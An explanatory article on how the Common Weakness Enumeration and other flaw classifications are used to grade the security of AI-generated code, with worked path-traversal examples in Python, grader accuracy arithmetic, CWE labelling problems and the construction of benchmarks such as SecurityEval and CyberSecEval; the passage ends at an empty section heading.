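# Using CWE and other software weakness classifications to grade AI-generated code

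## What is a software weakness, and how is generated code graded for it?

AI coding assistants use large language models to write code from a description or to continue a half-finished file. Some of this code is insecure, and since at least 2021 researchers have tried to measure how much. Most of them take their categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring flaws in software and hardware. They pick a flaw, give a model a programming task in which it could easily arise, and check whether the code contains it. The model's score is the share of its answers that are insecure.

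### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and CVE records

A weakness is a type of flaw that can make an attack possible, such as building a database query from unchecked input. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular piece of software. Under the definition in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, exploiting it must also harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

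A CVE record is a public entry for one known vulnerability in one product. The letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each record belongs to a unique identifier, which, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, lets different parties know that they are discussing the same vulnerability. Most records also carry a CWE number for the weakness behind the problem. One weakness can account for a great many of them: GCVE's *CWE-22*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 15,997 records under that single number. (The tally includes security advisories from GitHub, the code-hosting company, so some vulnerabilities may appear in it twice.)

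CWE is the list of weakness types. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and volunteers from companies, universities and government agencies help to write the entries. The first public draft appeared in March 2006. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, the draft drew on an earlier list that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records under roughly 290 types of flaw. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 and, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), has 956 weaknesses, some very general and some specific to one programming language. According to MITRE's *User Stories*, the people who consult the entries include programmers looking for a fix, hardware engineers planning tests, architects checking what a scanner has found, and incident teams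 who need to describe a vulnerability to customers without publishing the faulty code.

### A function that serves files

Suppose a website keeps documents in one folder and lets visitors download them by name. A programmer might write this in Python:

```python
import os

BASE = "/srv/app/files"

def download(name):
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
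```

A visitor who asks for `report.pdf` gets `/srv/app/files/report.pdf`, but one who asks for `../../../etc/passwd` gets `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, because each `..` moves the path up one folder, out of `files`, `app` and `srv`. This weakness is called path traversal, and its number in the catalogue is CWE-22. The function also allows it in a second way that is easier to overlook. If the visitor sends `/etc/passwd`, Python's `os.path.join` discards the base folder because the path is absolute. MITRE's *CWE-22* includes almost the same Python mistake among its examples, and its list of real cases includes a Python package with that mistake.

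A safe version works out where the path really leads before deciding whether to open it:

```python
def download(name):
    base = os.path.realpath(BASE)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
        raise PermissionError("outside the download folder")
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The call to `realpath` removes every `..` and follows any symbolic links (files that point to other files) before the function compares the result with the base folder. This order matters because `..` can defeat a check made on the original path. In an example from MITRE, code checks whether a path begins with `/safe_dir/` and then uses it, so `/safe_dir/../important.dat` gets through. Another example deletes only the first `../` from the input, so an attacker can send more than one. Both programs are insecure despite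 containing a visible security check, which makes them hard to grade by appearance.

Whether the unsafe function is a vulnerability depends on where it runs. On a public website it is one, because strangers choose the file name. In a script that someone runs on their own laptop with file names they type themselves, the weakness is still there, but nobody gains anything by exploiting it. MITRE similarly notes that automated scanners may need tuning to set aside path traversal that only an administrator could exploit. If the function shipped in a product and somebody reported it, the problem could get its own CVE record.

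### From a weakness to a rate

To turn an entry like CWE-22 into a percentage, evaluators use the classification when they choose the tasks, set the grader's rules, and sum the results.

Researchers first choose a weakness and write a task likely to provoke it. That weakness is the task's target CWE. For CWE-22, the task might read: "Write a function that returns the contents of a file in `/srv/app/files`. The user supplies the file name." The prompt doesn't mention security. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) avoids even variable names containing "safe" or "unsafe", to imitate a user who knows or cares little about attacks. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which compares seven models, also never names the weakness in its prompts.

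The second sentence of that imaginary prompt matters because it says that a user supplies the name. Without it, a model could reasonably write code for a trusted caller, and that code could not fairly be called insecure. Peng and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving this vague.

Next, the evaluators collect several answers to each task, since a model can write safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on the next. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) asked GitHub Copilot, which was new at the time, for up to 25 completions per task. They discarded completions with serious syntax errors and automatically fixed minor errors, such as a missing brace.

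Methods differ in their grader, meaning whatever decides whether a sample counts as secure. Often it is a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in source code without running it. A common choice is GitHub's CodeQL, which can trace untrusted input through a program to a dangerous operation, such as opening a file. Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL where they could and otherwise read the code themselves. For each task they set CodeQL to check only for the target CWE, so a download function that resisted path traversal but contained a hard-coded password would have counted as secure. They also did not check whether the code did its job.

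A dynamic test runs the code instead. For the download function, a tester could put a secret file just outside the base folder, call `download("../secret.txt")`, and see whether the secret comes back. The tester also has to check that the function works normally, because a `download` that always returns nothing would pass the security test. Peng and colleagues built both kinds of test for 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five programming languages. For every task they also wrote a secure solution and at least one that works but is insecure. The secure solution has to pass every test, and the insecure one has to pass the functional tests but fail a security test, which is a decent check on the tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) adopts their benchmark largely because a sample fails only if it misbehaves under an actual attack input. Other evaluators have a language model or a person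 judge the code.

These graders measure slightly different things. Pearce and colleagues call a program "vulnerable" if it definitely shows the characteristics of a CWE. They don't consider whether it can be exploited, so in the terms used above, they counted weaknesses. A successful dynamic test comes closer to demonstrating a vulnerability because an attack has worked, although on a fragment in a test harness rather than a product with real users. Papers in this field use the two words loosely, so it helps to check what the grader did before drawing conclusions from either.

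Last, the evaluators report a rate. Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of 1,689 programs vulnerable by their criteria. A figure like that depends on how many samples each CWE contributed. Suppose a test has ten samples for path traversal, six of them insecure, and thirty for SQL injection (CWE-89, the database-query flaw), three of them insecure. Pooling the samples gives 9 insecure out of 40, or 22.5%. Averaging the rates for the two weaknesses, 60% and 10%, gives 35%. Both figures are correct for the same code, and they differ only because the evaluator combined the categories differently. Weighting the flaws by severity would change the figure again.

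### How a grader can be wrong

A grader can miss insecure code or flag secure code. Peng and colleagues show both errors in a single CodeQL rule for checks on web addresses. The rule catches two insecure programs, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one. Running the code does not entirely prevent these errors. A dynamic test that tries only `../` would pass a download function that rejects any name containing `..` but still opens `/etc/passwd`.

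To measure these errors, evaluators need to know which samples are actually vulnerable. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used human review to label 1,080 samples, ten for each of 108 tasks, as secure or vulnerable, and then compared the static analysers' reports with those labels. The table below makes the same comparison for 100 invented samples of the download function.

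| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly insecure | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Truly secure | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly insecure samples that the grader flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are truly insecure, here 30 of 42, or about 71%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly secure samples that the grader flags, here 12 of 60, or 20%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, but the two have different denominators. If nearly all the code is secure, a grader can have a low false-positive rate and still have poor precision.

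This grader would report that 42% of the code is insecure, which is close to the true rate of 40%, but it misjudged 22 of the 100 samples. The rates are close because its ten misses and twelve false alarms nearly cancel out, so a plausible overall rate is weak evidence that the grader works.

The cancelling also stops as soon as the code changes. If *p* is the true share of insecure samples, then

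reported rate = recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*).

If a newer model halves the true share to 20%, and the grader's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, the reported rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.31. The true share has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the reported rate has fallen by only 11. Precision drops to 48%, because 16 of every 31 flagged samples are false alarms. An evaluator who knows the recall and false-positive rate for this kind of code can solve the formula for the true share, but both rates may well differ between weaknesses or between models' coding styles.

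### Why evaluators use CWE

Researchers use CWE instead of their own lists of flaws partly because people had trouble working without a common list. Before CWE, according to MITRE, similar problems had different names, familiar terms had several meanings, and some descriptions covered the attack or its consequences but left out the mistake that allowed it. Even now, some people say "path traversal" and others say "directory traversal". Researchers who cite CWE-22 are at least claiming to study the same flaw, whichever name they use.

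The catalogue also saves evaluators work. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, an entry must describe the mistake, illustrate it, suggest ways to prevent it and point to real vulnerabilities it has caused. The entry for path traversal includes faulty code in Perl, Java, PHP and Python, several attack strings, and a few repaired programs, which together give an evaluator most of what they need for a task, a security test and a reference solution. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) started from the 82 weaknesses that MITRE lists for C and the 86 for C++, merged those that overlapped, and ended up with 84 prompts. MITRE also publishes a yearly Top 25 of the most dangerous weaknesses, which is a defensible place to start for anyone with a limited budget.

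CWE was also meant from the start to provide a baseline for judging security scanners, and analysers such as CodeQL can already tie their findings to CWE numbers. An evaluator who wants to grade for CWE-89 can therefore run only the matching rules. Pearce and colleagues took tasks from CodeQL's documentation and MITRE's examples, and wrote others themselves. They rated CodeQL's documentation as the best source because its tasks were ready for CodeQL to grade. But an analyser presumably handles the examples in its own documentation well, so tasks chosen this way are likely to show the grader at its best.

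## How does CWE divide up security flaws, and do the divisions suit grading?

Categories are easiest to grade with when they don't overlap, cover every flaw and sit at one level of detail. If they overlap, one bug can count twice. If they leave gaps, some bugs fit no category, and if they mix levels, rates for different categories are hard to compare. CWE falls short on all three. Its entries form a web with several levels, and a single line of code often fits many of them. How much this harms an evaluation depends mainly on whether the grader has to match labels.

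### Four levels of detail

CWE sorts weaknesses into four levels of generality. Pillars are the most general, followed by classes, bases and variants. The levels roughly reflect how many of what MITRE calls "dimensions" an entry specifies, such as the faulty behaviour, the resource involved, and the language or technology. A class typically describes one or two dimensions, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

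Here is one route from top to bottom, for the path traversal flaw in the download function:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | CWE-706, use of an incorrectly resolved name or reference |
| Base | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Base | CWE-23, relative path traversal (with `..`) |
| Variant | CWE-24, traversal with a name such as `../filedir` |

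CWE-664 is so broad that a programmer learns almost nothing from it about a flaw in their code, while CWE-24 is narrow enough to describe a specific attack string. The base entries between these extremes are usually the most useful because they are detailed enough to suggest a test and a repair.

CWE-22 is the parent of CWE-23, although both are bases, so an evaluator who selects all the bases won't get a set of separate categories. The usual order of classes above bases is reversed in one place, where CWE-114, a class, sits beneath CWE-73, a base that covers user control of file names. GCVE's *External Control of File Name or Path* reproduces a maintenance note in which MITRE acknowledges that this suggests "some abstraction problems" for future versions to resolve.

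### Two lists that described the same trouble

Some of the overlap comes from how MITRE built the catalogue. The first public draft, released in March 2006, was based on PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers. According to MITRE, the project also drew on suppliers of code analysers, work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a 2005 taxonomy of coding errors. Version 1.0, released in September 2008, arranged the entries separately for developers and for researchers.

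CWE-22 and CWE-73 show how these sources overlapped. Both entered the catalogue on 19 July 2006, in the third draft. CWE-22 came from PLOVER, while CWE-73 came from the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms and kept its old name, "Path Manipulation", until 2008. The two lists described the danger of letting strangers supply file names differently, and MITRE kept both descriptions. CWE-22 concerns an escape from a folder and CWE-73 concerns who chooses the file, but much insecure code has both weaknesses.

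CWE's names also don't always match MITRE's aim of describing mistakes rather than attacks. MITRE acknowledges on the page for CWE-22 that "path traversal" is a term for an attack, and adds that the root causes of many variants are probably under-studied.

### Views, chains and composites

A view is a selection of CWE entries that MITRE has arranged for a particular purpose. *CWE List Version 5.0* has more than fifty views, including ones for software written in C, weaknesses in mobile apps and old editions of the Top 25. Two views matter most to evaluators.

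The Research Concepts view, View-1000, arranges weaknesses by behaviour. MITRE intends it to connect every weakness to at least one parent or child, with as little overlap as possible. The Software Development view, View-699, groups weaknesses under headings that programmers know, such as "File Handling Issues". It leaves out most of the very general and very specific entries. According to the notes that CVE Find reproduces, one weakness can appear under several headings, so adding up the findings under each heading may count some of them twice.

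An entry can also have different parents in different views. In Research Concepts, the parents of CWE-73 are CWE-642, which covers outside control of important data, and CWE-610, which covers outside control of references to resources. In the view that follows the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, its parent is CWE-20, improper input validation. An evaluator who reports counting all descendants of CWE-20 therefore needs to state which view was used.

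CWE also describes how weaknesses combine. In a chain, one weakness leads to another. In MITRE's example, a debugger for a learning management tool uses outside input to find old session logs (CWE-73) but fails to validate the path properly (CWE-20), which allows traversal with `../` (CWE-24). In a composite, several weaknesses have to be present together. An example is cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in.

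Few of these combinations have their own entries. MITRE's *Differences between Version 2.4 and Version 2.5*, from 2013, counts three chains and five composites among 940 entries. They still matter for grading because they explain much of the overlap. MITRE's description of View-1000, quoted in the online guide Risk Based Prioritization, suggests that chains and composites may be why "mutual exclusivity is difficult to achieve" in classifications of security errors. In the learning management tool, all three labels are correct because they describe successive steps of the same failure, so a grader that accepts only one label has to pick a step.

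### Five labels for one function

At least five CWE entries fit the unsafe `download` function. If a benchmark's target is CWE-22, a grader's finding counts under exact matching only if it is labeled CWE-22. Under ancestor matching, a finding labeled with any entry below CWE-22 in the Research Concepts view also counts.

| Label | Why the function fits | MITRE's guidance | Exact match | Ancestor match |
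|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | A file name can lead outside the folder | Allowed with review | Yes | Yes |
| CWE-23, relative path traversal | `../` leads out of the folder | Allowed | No | Yes |
| CWE-36, absolute path traversal | `/etc/passwd` replaces the folder | Suggested as an alternative to CWE-22 | No | Yes |
| CWE-73, external control of file name or path | The visitor chooses which file to open | Allowed | No | No |
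| CWE-20, improper input validation | The function never checks the name | Discouraged | No | No |

CWE-73 and CWE-20 fail both tests because MITRE lists them as weaknesses that can precede CWE-22 in a chain, not as its parents or children. A program that climbs the hierarchy therefore never connects them to CWE-22.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a grader catches all of 20 insecure versions of `download`, so its true recall is 100%. It labels eight as CWE-22, four as CWE-23, two as CWE-36, four as CWE-73 and two as CWE-20. Exact matching gives it a recall of 8 out of 20, or 40%, and ancestor matching gives it 14 out of 20, or 70%.

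Recall also depends on the target and the view, even when the code and the grader stay the same. If the benchmark's author had chosen CWE-23 as the target, recall would be 20% under either rule, because its parent, CWE-22, doesn't count as a descendant. With CWE-20 as the target, recall is 10% in the Research Concepts view and 30% in the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms view, where the four findings for CWE-73 also count.

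Real vulnerabilities also get inconsistent labels. Exploit Intel's *CWE-73*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists a path traversal through `os.path.join` in a program called Piano LED Visualizer. Judging by the entry's title, this is the same mistake as in `download`, but neither exact nor ancestor matching against CWE-22 would accept CWE-73. According to GCVE, GitHub assigned both CWE-35, a variant of relative path traversal, and CWE-73 to a flaw in jsPDF, a library that makes PDF files. Exact matching against CWE-22 would reject both labels, but ancestor matching would accept CWE-35.

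Experts can even disagree about whether safe code fits an entry. Under MITRE's definition of CWE-73, the attacker must be able to choose the path and must gain something they should not have. The repaired `download` function doesn't meet the second condition, because visitors can reach only the files meant for them. But dipsylala's *CWE-73*, a practitioner's guide, applies the label whenever user input controls file paths, including when users can freely choose files inside an allowed folder. A grader who followed that guide could reasonably mark the repaired function as insecure. The guide also treats CWE-22 as a subset of CWE-73, but MITRE does not.

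These problems don't affect dynamic tests, which don't need labels. They arise when an evaluator compares the output of a static analyser or a language model with an expected CWE number. Ancestor matching works better than exact matching in this example, but it still misses chains, and it accepts too many labels if the expected CWE is a class or a pillar. A better method is to list the acceptable labels for each task in advance and check that the finding points to the faulty line. For `download`, that list would probably contain CWE-22, its descendants and CWE-73. Whether to accept CWE-20 is harder to decide, because so much code lacks some check that the label is weak evidence that the tool or model understood the bug.

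### Which labels MITRE allows

MITRE marks each CWE entry as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for labeling real vulnerabilities. It prohibits views because they aren't weaknesses. It prefers bases and variants as labels, but warns people not to force a flaw into a low-level entry just to satisfy this preference.

MITRE's *CWE-20* marks that class as discouraged. According to its mapping notes, as GCVE reproduces them, people often misuse it in reports with little information, when a more specific entry would do. The label is still widely used. CIRCL's *CWE-20*, from a database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 16,828 vulnerabilities under it, slightly more than GCVE's public database has under CWE-22.

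MITRE's guidance also changes. In July 2024 its catalogue simply allowed CWE-22, but since version 4.19, released in December 2025, it has advised considering CWE-23 and CWE-36 first. Vulnerability records mostly don't reflect this advice. GCVE's *CWE-23* lists 931 vulnerabilities, against almost 16,000 for its parent, CWE-22, and it seems unlikely that so few path traversals involve `..`, which CWE-23 covers. A language model trained on public records would probably choose CWE-22 too, and a benchmark that strictly followed the newest guidance would mark it down for using the same label as most human experts.

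### How steady are the experts' labels?

The best evidence comes from MITRE's work on its yearly Top 25. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that MITRE collected 39,080 CVE records published in the year to 1 June 2025 and selected 9,468 of them (24%) for possible relabelling.

An automated scan chose these records because their labels were too abstract or commonly misused, or because a keyword tool suggested a different label, so the 24% is not an error rate. MITRE calls the keyword list imperfect. Some of the 9,468 labels were surely fine, and some of the other 29,612 were presumably wrong in ways the scan couldn't detect.

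MITRE then asked the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that had published the records to check them. Many CNAs are software companies labelling flaws in their own products. MITRE contacted 281 of them, and 170 replied, covering 2,459 records. They either corrected or confirmed the labels, but MITRE gives one total for both, so the figure doesn't show how often they corrected a label. It also doesn't measure agreement, which would require two people to label the same flaw without seeing each other's answer.

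The CNA with the most records under review (1,884) often gave a correct specific label and then added its parent. The Top 25 formula counts every label, so these extra parents pushed the general entries up the ranking. MITRE removed a parent wherever the same CNA had also assigned its child. A static analyser that reports both CWE-22 and its child CWE-23 for the same line would inflate a benchmark's totals in the same way, which is a good reason to count insecure samples rather than findings.

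The team also tried a language model for the first time. Chris Madden of Yahoo built a tool with access to the whole CWE catalogue that suggested more specific labels. MITRE did not always accept the suggestions but considered them a good starting point in certain cases. The tool sometimes seemed to find low-level details in linked documents that an analyst would probably have missed for lack of time or expertise.

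Some CVE records are hard to label because they describe more than one flaw. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board discussed records that put several vulnerabilities under one identifier, and it is preparing to make its advice against this a requirement. For now, researchers who use a CVE record's label as the correct answer for a piece of code should check that the label describes a flaw in that code.

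### The view with 130 weaknesses

For years, most public statistics were based on a much smaller version of CWE than the full catalogue. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds details such as severity scores and CWE labels to CVE records. MITRE dates the NVD's first selection of CWE entries to the summer of 2007. In 2016 NIST moved to a list based on View-1003, "Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities", which now has 130 weaknesses. If none of the listed weaknesses fitted, the record got the label "NVD-CWE-Other".

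MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* (View-1003) states that it is incomplete by design. One of MITRE's training examples is a program that reads past the end of a buffer. CWE-126, buffer over-read, fits perfectly, but the actual record has CWE-125 because View-1003 doesn't include CWE-126. MITRE considers this "close enough" because CWE-125 is the parent of CWE-126.

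Until the 2025 edition, MITRE mapped all labels to this view before it calculated the Top 25. It replaced any label that wasn't among the 130 with the nearest ancestor that was, and left the label out of the count if there was no such ancestor. CWE-23 and CWE-36, for example, would both have become CWE-22. In 2025, MITRE used the labels as people had assigned them.

The new method follows the records more closely, but it makes the 2025 list hard to compare with earlier ones. A general weakness can now fall in the ranking without becoming rarer, because its children no longer add to its total. Partly for this reason, researchers who chose tasks from the 2024 list may be testing different weaknesses from those who used the 2025 list, so it would be wrong to call a difference in their results a trend in AI-generated code.

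The vast majority of assigned labels fall within the 130 categories of View-1003, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts*. This is weak evidence that 130 categories are enough, because the NVD's analysts were choosing from that view.

Merging labels can still make sense in a small study. With ten samples per weakness, separate rates for relative and absolute path traversal would be mostly noise. The evaluator should report the merge, though, and keep the original labels so that others can split them again.

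### What changed in version 5.0

CWE 5.0 added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three, a small change for a catalogue of 956. The larger change was to the data model, the structure in which programs read the catalogue. MITRE counted 1,179 entries with major changes, compared with 128 in the previous version. Many of these changes presumably come from the new structure rather than from new ideas about the flaws.

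MITRE renamed "categories", the headings that collect related weaknesses, to "groupings", because people kept confusing categories with classes. It also added two features to address problems described above. The first is that entries and the links between them can now include explicit dimensions, so a link from parent to child might show that the child concerns a more specific kind of resource. The second is a new relationship called "Overlaps" for weaknesses that partly overlap, which MITRE describes as uncommon.

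The change barely affects a benchmark with a fixed list of target CWEs, because IDs such as CWE-22 stay the same and even deprecated entries remain in the catalogue. Benchmarks that read the catalogue automatically are more exposed. The element that used to hold categories has gone, and the file has a new XML namespace, which programs use to find the right elements. A script written for the old format may crash or, worse, find nothing and carry on. An ancestor matcher that can no longer read the links between entries could fall back to exact matching, which in the example above would cut recall from 70% to 40% with no change in the code under test.

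MITRE published a parallel version, 4.21, for programs that need the old format, although it includes some of the new information only as notes or in reduced form. Evaluators can use it to delay moving to 5.0, but those who adopt 5.0 will have to decide whether overlapping weaknesses should count as a match. The "Overlaps" relationship works in both directions, so a matching rule that checks only a weakness's ancestors will miss it.

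Smaller releases can matter too. In January 2026 MITRE issued an unscheduled update, 4.19.1, because the view for the 2025 Top 25 contained incorrect relationships. Any task list built from that view before then may be wrong. The change history of CWE-22 records that in November 2024 a MITRE employee found a weakness in the "good code" of its Python example. Before then, a benchmark could have copied an insecure reference solution from that page.

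Subsets also change as the catalogue grows. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.7 and Version 4.8* gives 927 weaknesses for version 4.8, from 2022, which is 29 fewer than now. A benchmark described as covering "all CWEs for C" should therefore state the CWE version, and its developers should save a copy of the entries and links they used.

### Coverage, and what MITRE intended

The catalogue keeps growing because people keep finding flaws that don't fit its existing entries. One of the new entries in version 5.0, CWE-1461, describes security-relevant differences between how a hardware design behaves in simulation and how it behaves once built. A working group with members from Intel, Siemens, several universities and others wrote it. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, another group exists to fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI-related weaknesses. Coverage of older,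 familiar weaknesses also has gaps. For example, the page for path traversal notes that one variant, `//../`, has no entry.

This is only a mild problem for a benchmark that chooses its weaknesses in advance, since it was never going to cover everything. It is more serious for a grader that reviews code without a preset list and has to give every flaw a CWE number. When no entry fits, the grader will probably use a vague label such as CWE-20 or leave the flaw out.

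MITRE would reply to such complaints that it never intended CWE to be a set of scoring categories. Besides the baseline for security tools, CWE's original goals included a common language for weaknesses and support for finding, reducing and preventing them. Terms in a common language can overlap and still be useful. For example, people use both "theft" and "burglary", even though many burglaries involve theft.

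That defence is weaker for the baseline. If one scanner reports a faulty line as CWE-22 and another reports it as CWE-73, a baseline for tools should show that they agree, but comparing CWE numbers alone won't show this. Evaluators can fix this with a list of accepted labels for each task, as described above, but they have to compile it themselves.

### Would another classification grade better?

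Four other schemes come up often, and each classifies something different.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, uses its Top 10 to draw attention to broad categories of risk in web applications. MITRE puts CWE-22 under the 2025 edition's first risk, broken access control. The practitioner's guide puts CWE-73 under insecure design, and dipsylala's *CWE-20* puts improper input validation under injection. So the download function could belong to three of the ten risks, depending on which of these correct CWE labels somebody gave it. The categories also change between editions. In 2007, 2010 and 2013, CWE-22 was under "insecure direct object references". The Top 10 is fine for explaining results to people who won't read the code, but it's a poor basis for comparing models or results from different years.

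The SEI CERT coding standards, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, consist of rules and recommendations for programmers. One rule in the Perl standard is to canonicalize path names before validating them, which means working out where a path really leads before checking it. The unsafe `download` breaks that rule and the repaired one follows it. Rules like this suit static analysers and human reviewers, who can check compliance without inventing an attack. But code can break a rule and still be harmless where it runs. The standards cover C, C++, Java, Android and Perl, so they don't help directly with Python, a very common language in tests of AI assistants. CWE 5.0 added a view for a Python guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, which may fill the gap.

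Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw devised the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms to help programmers recognise errors in their code. The scheme has seven broad groups, such as input validation and the misuse of programming interfaces, plus an eighth for problems in the surrounding environment. The download function's flaw falls under input validation, as path manipulation. With so few groups, each gets enough samples for a stable rate, so the scheme is useful for a rough breakdown of the kinds of mistake a model makes. However, it is too coarse to design a test from, and it is two decades old.

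NIST's Bugs Framework describes a weakness as a cause, a faulty operation and a result, and the result of one weakness can become the cause of the next. For `download`, the description would run from a missing check, through use of the unchecked file name, to access to a file outside the folder. The framework therefore represents chains directly, whereas CWE has five partly competing labels.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Where `download` goes | Best use in grading |
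|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Weaknesses | CWE-22, 23, 36, 73 or 20 | Choosing tasks, connecting findings to tools |
| OWASP Top 10 (2025) | Risks | Broken access control, if the label is CWE-22 | Summaries for non-specialists |
| SEI CERT standards | Rules | Breaks the rule on canonicalizing paths | Code review and reference solutions |
| Seven Pernicious Kingdoms | Errors | Path manipulation, under input validation | A rough breakdown of mistakes |
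| Bugs Framework | Causes and consequences | Missing check, trusted name, wrong file | Explaining why code failed |

The Bugs Framework looks like the best of these for deciding whether two graders have found the same bug, because two descriptions can agree on the cause even if they stop at different points in the chain. But it would probably take more work to use than CWE. Analysers already attach CWE numbers to their findings, while somebody would probably have to write the Bugs Framework descriptions by hand for every task and every flaw that a grader reports.

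## How do evaluations turn CWE entries into coding tasks?

Evaluators have four common ways of turning a CWE entry into a programming task. *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022) adapts faulty code from documentation, while *LLMSecEval* (Tony, Mutas and colleagues, 2023) describes existing programs in plain English. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) searches open-source projects for insecure lines. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the vulnerable code out of a real project and has a model fill the gap.

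| Benchmark | Starting material | Tasks | Languages | CWEs |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| SecurityEval | Faulty examples, mostly from documentation | 130 | Python | 75 |
| LLMSecEval | Programs that GitHub Copilot wrote | 150 | Python and C | 18 |
| CyberSecEval | Insecure lines in open-source code | 1,404 | C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Rust | 50 |
| A.S.E | Projects with CVE records | 120 | PHP, Python, Go, JavaScript, Java | 4 |

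The CyberSecEval task count is the number of prompts in a later, corrected set that Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) used in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*.

### Starting from documentation

Siddiq and Santos collected 85 faulty Python programs. They took 36 from the documentation of CodeQL and 34 from the rules of Sonar, both static analysers, and four from Pearce and colleagues. Only 11 came from CWE entries, because most of CWE's example code is in other languages, such as Java, C and PHP. To cover more weaknesses, they wrote another 45 programs, following the patterns in CWE's examples.

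They then cut each program down to its opening lines and a comment describing what the function should do. The model has to write the rest. For CWE-22, the task might be:

```python
from flask import Flask, request
app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/download")
def download():
    """
    Get the file name from the request and return
    the contents of that file in /srv/app/files.
    """
```

One of SecurityEval's four real tasks for CWE-22 is very similar, except that its comment also includes an instruction to validate the file name. Another task is to write a function that reads a JSON file from a web address. Many graders would put that task under server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Overlaps between CWE entries can therefore affect a benchmark before any model generates code.

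SecurityEval covers many weaknesses but has few prompts for each. Of its 75 CWEs, 46 have a single prompt, SQL injection has two, and the largest categories have six. The dataset has shrunk since publication. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 121 prompts for 69 CWEs.

### Starting from a finished program

The tasks that Pearce and colleagues wrote were half-finished files. These suit an autocomplete tool, but people often ask a chatbot for code in ordinary sentences. Tony and colleagues converted the files into such requests. For each of 54 scenarios, they took the three highest-ranked working programs that Copilot had produced, 162 in all, and had OpenAI's Codex model describe each one in English. Two of them then threw out 12 unusable descriptions and edited the others, deleting any warnings about vulnerabilities and replacing terms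 that belonged to one programming language. From the unsafe `download` function, this method might produce:

> Generate Python code for the following: A function that takes a file name, joins it to the folder /srv/app/files, opens the resulting path and returns the contents of the file.

This follows the original program closely, which is a problem if the original is insecure, and 85 of the 150 prompts come from vulnerable code. Deleting the warnings doesn't necessarily remove the flaw. In an example from the paper, Copilot's program redirects visitors to any address that passes a badly written check for example.com. The finished prompt specifies a check that "matches any URL that contains example.com". An attacker's address can contain that text, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will write an insecure redirect, and it seems harsh to count this against the model.

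The prompts leave the choice of language open, but 67 of them come from C programs. Tony and colleagues acknowledge that some weaknesses only matter in certain languages. Python manages memory automatically, for example, so a Python answer to a task meant to provoke a buffer overflow will usually be safe regardless of the model's ability to write secure code.

### Starting from insecure open-source code

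Bhatt and colleagues at Meta automated the search for tasks by building the Insecure Code Detector, a set of 189 static analysis rules, and running it on a large collection of open-source code. They made two kinds of prompt from the flagged lines. An autocomplete prompt consists of the ten lines before the flagged line. For an instruction prompt, a language model turns the flagged line and the code around it into a request for similar code.

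Suppose a rule flagged the line in `download` that opens the file. The autocomplete prompt would be everything before it:

```python
import os

BASE = "/srv/app/files"

def download(name):
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
```

When the code given to the model already contains the unsafe join, the model has to notice the problem and add a check before opening the file. An instruction based on the same line of open-source code might be "Write a Python function that returns the contents of a file in the download folder, given its name". This task is easier because the model can build the path safely from the start.

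This method produces many tasks with little effort, in eight languages, from code people wrote. Its main weakness is that the same detector chooses the tasks and grades the answers. Flaws the detector can't recognise never become tasks, and a model passes if it replaces the original flaw with one the detector misses.

Automation also let in some bad prompts. According to Datta and colleagues, a follow-up study by Hariharan and colleagues found that some prompts could only be satisfied with insecure code, and that others contained names and comments that hinted at the expected answer. Fixing these problems raised the share of secure answers by 10.4 and 17.7 percentage points respectively, which are large changes for a benchmark that measures how often models write insecure code. Hariharan and colleagues released the corrected set of 1,404 prompts, but the original benchmark is still in use.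 *CAT-RAG* (2026), an October paper on making generated code safer, names CyberSecEval as its main benchmark.

### Starting from a CVE record

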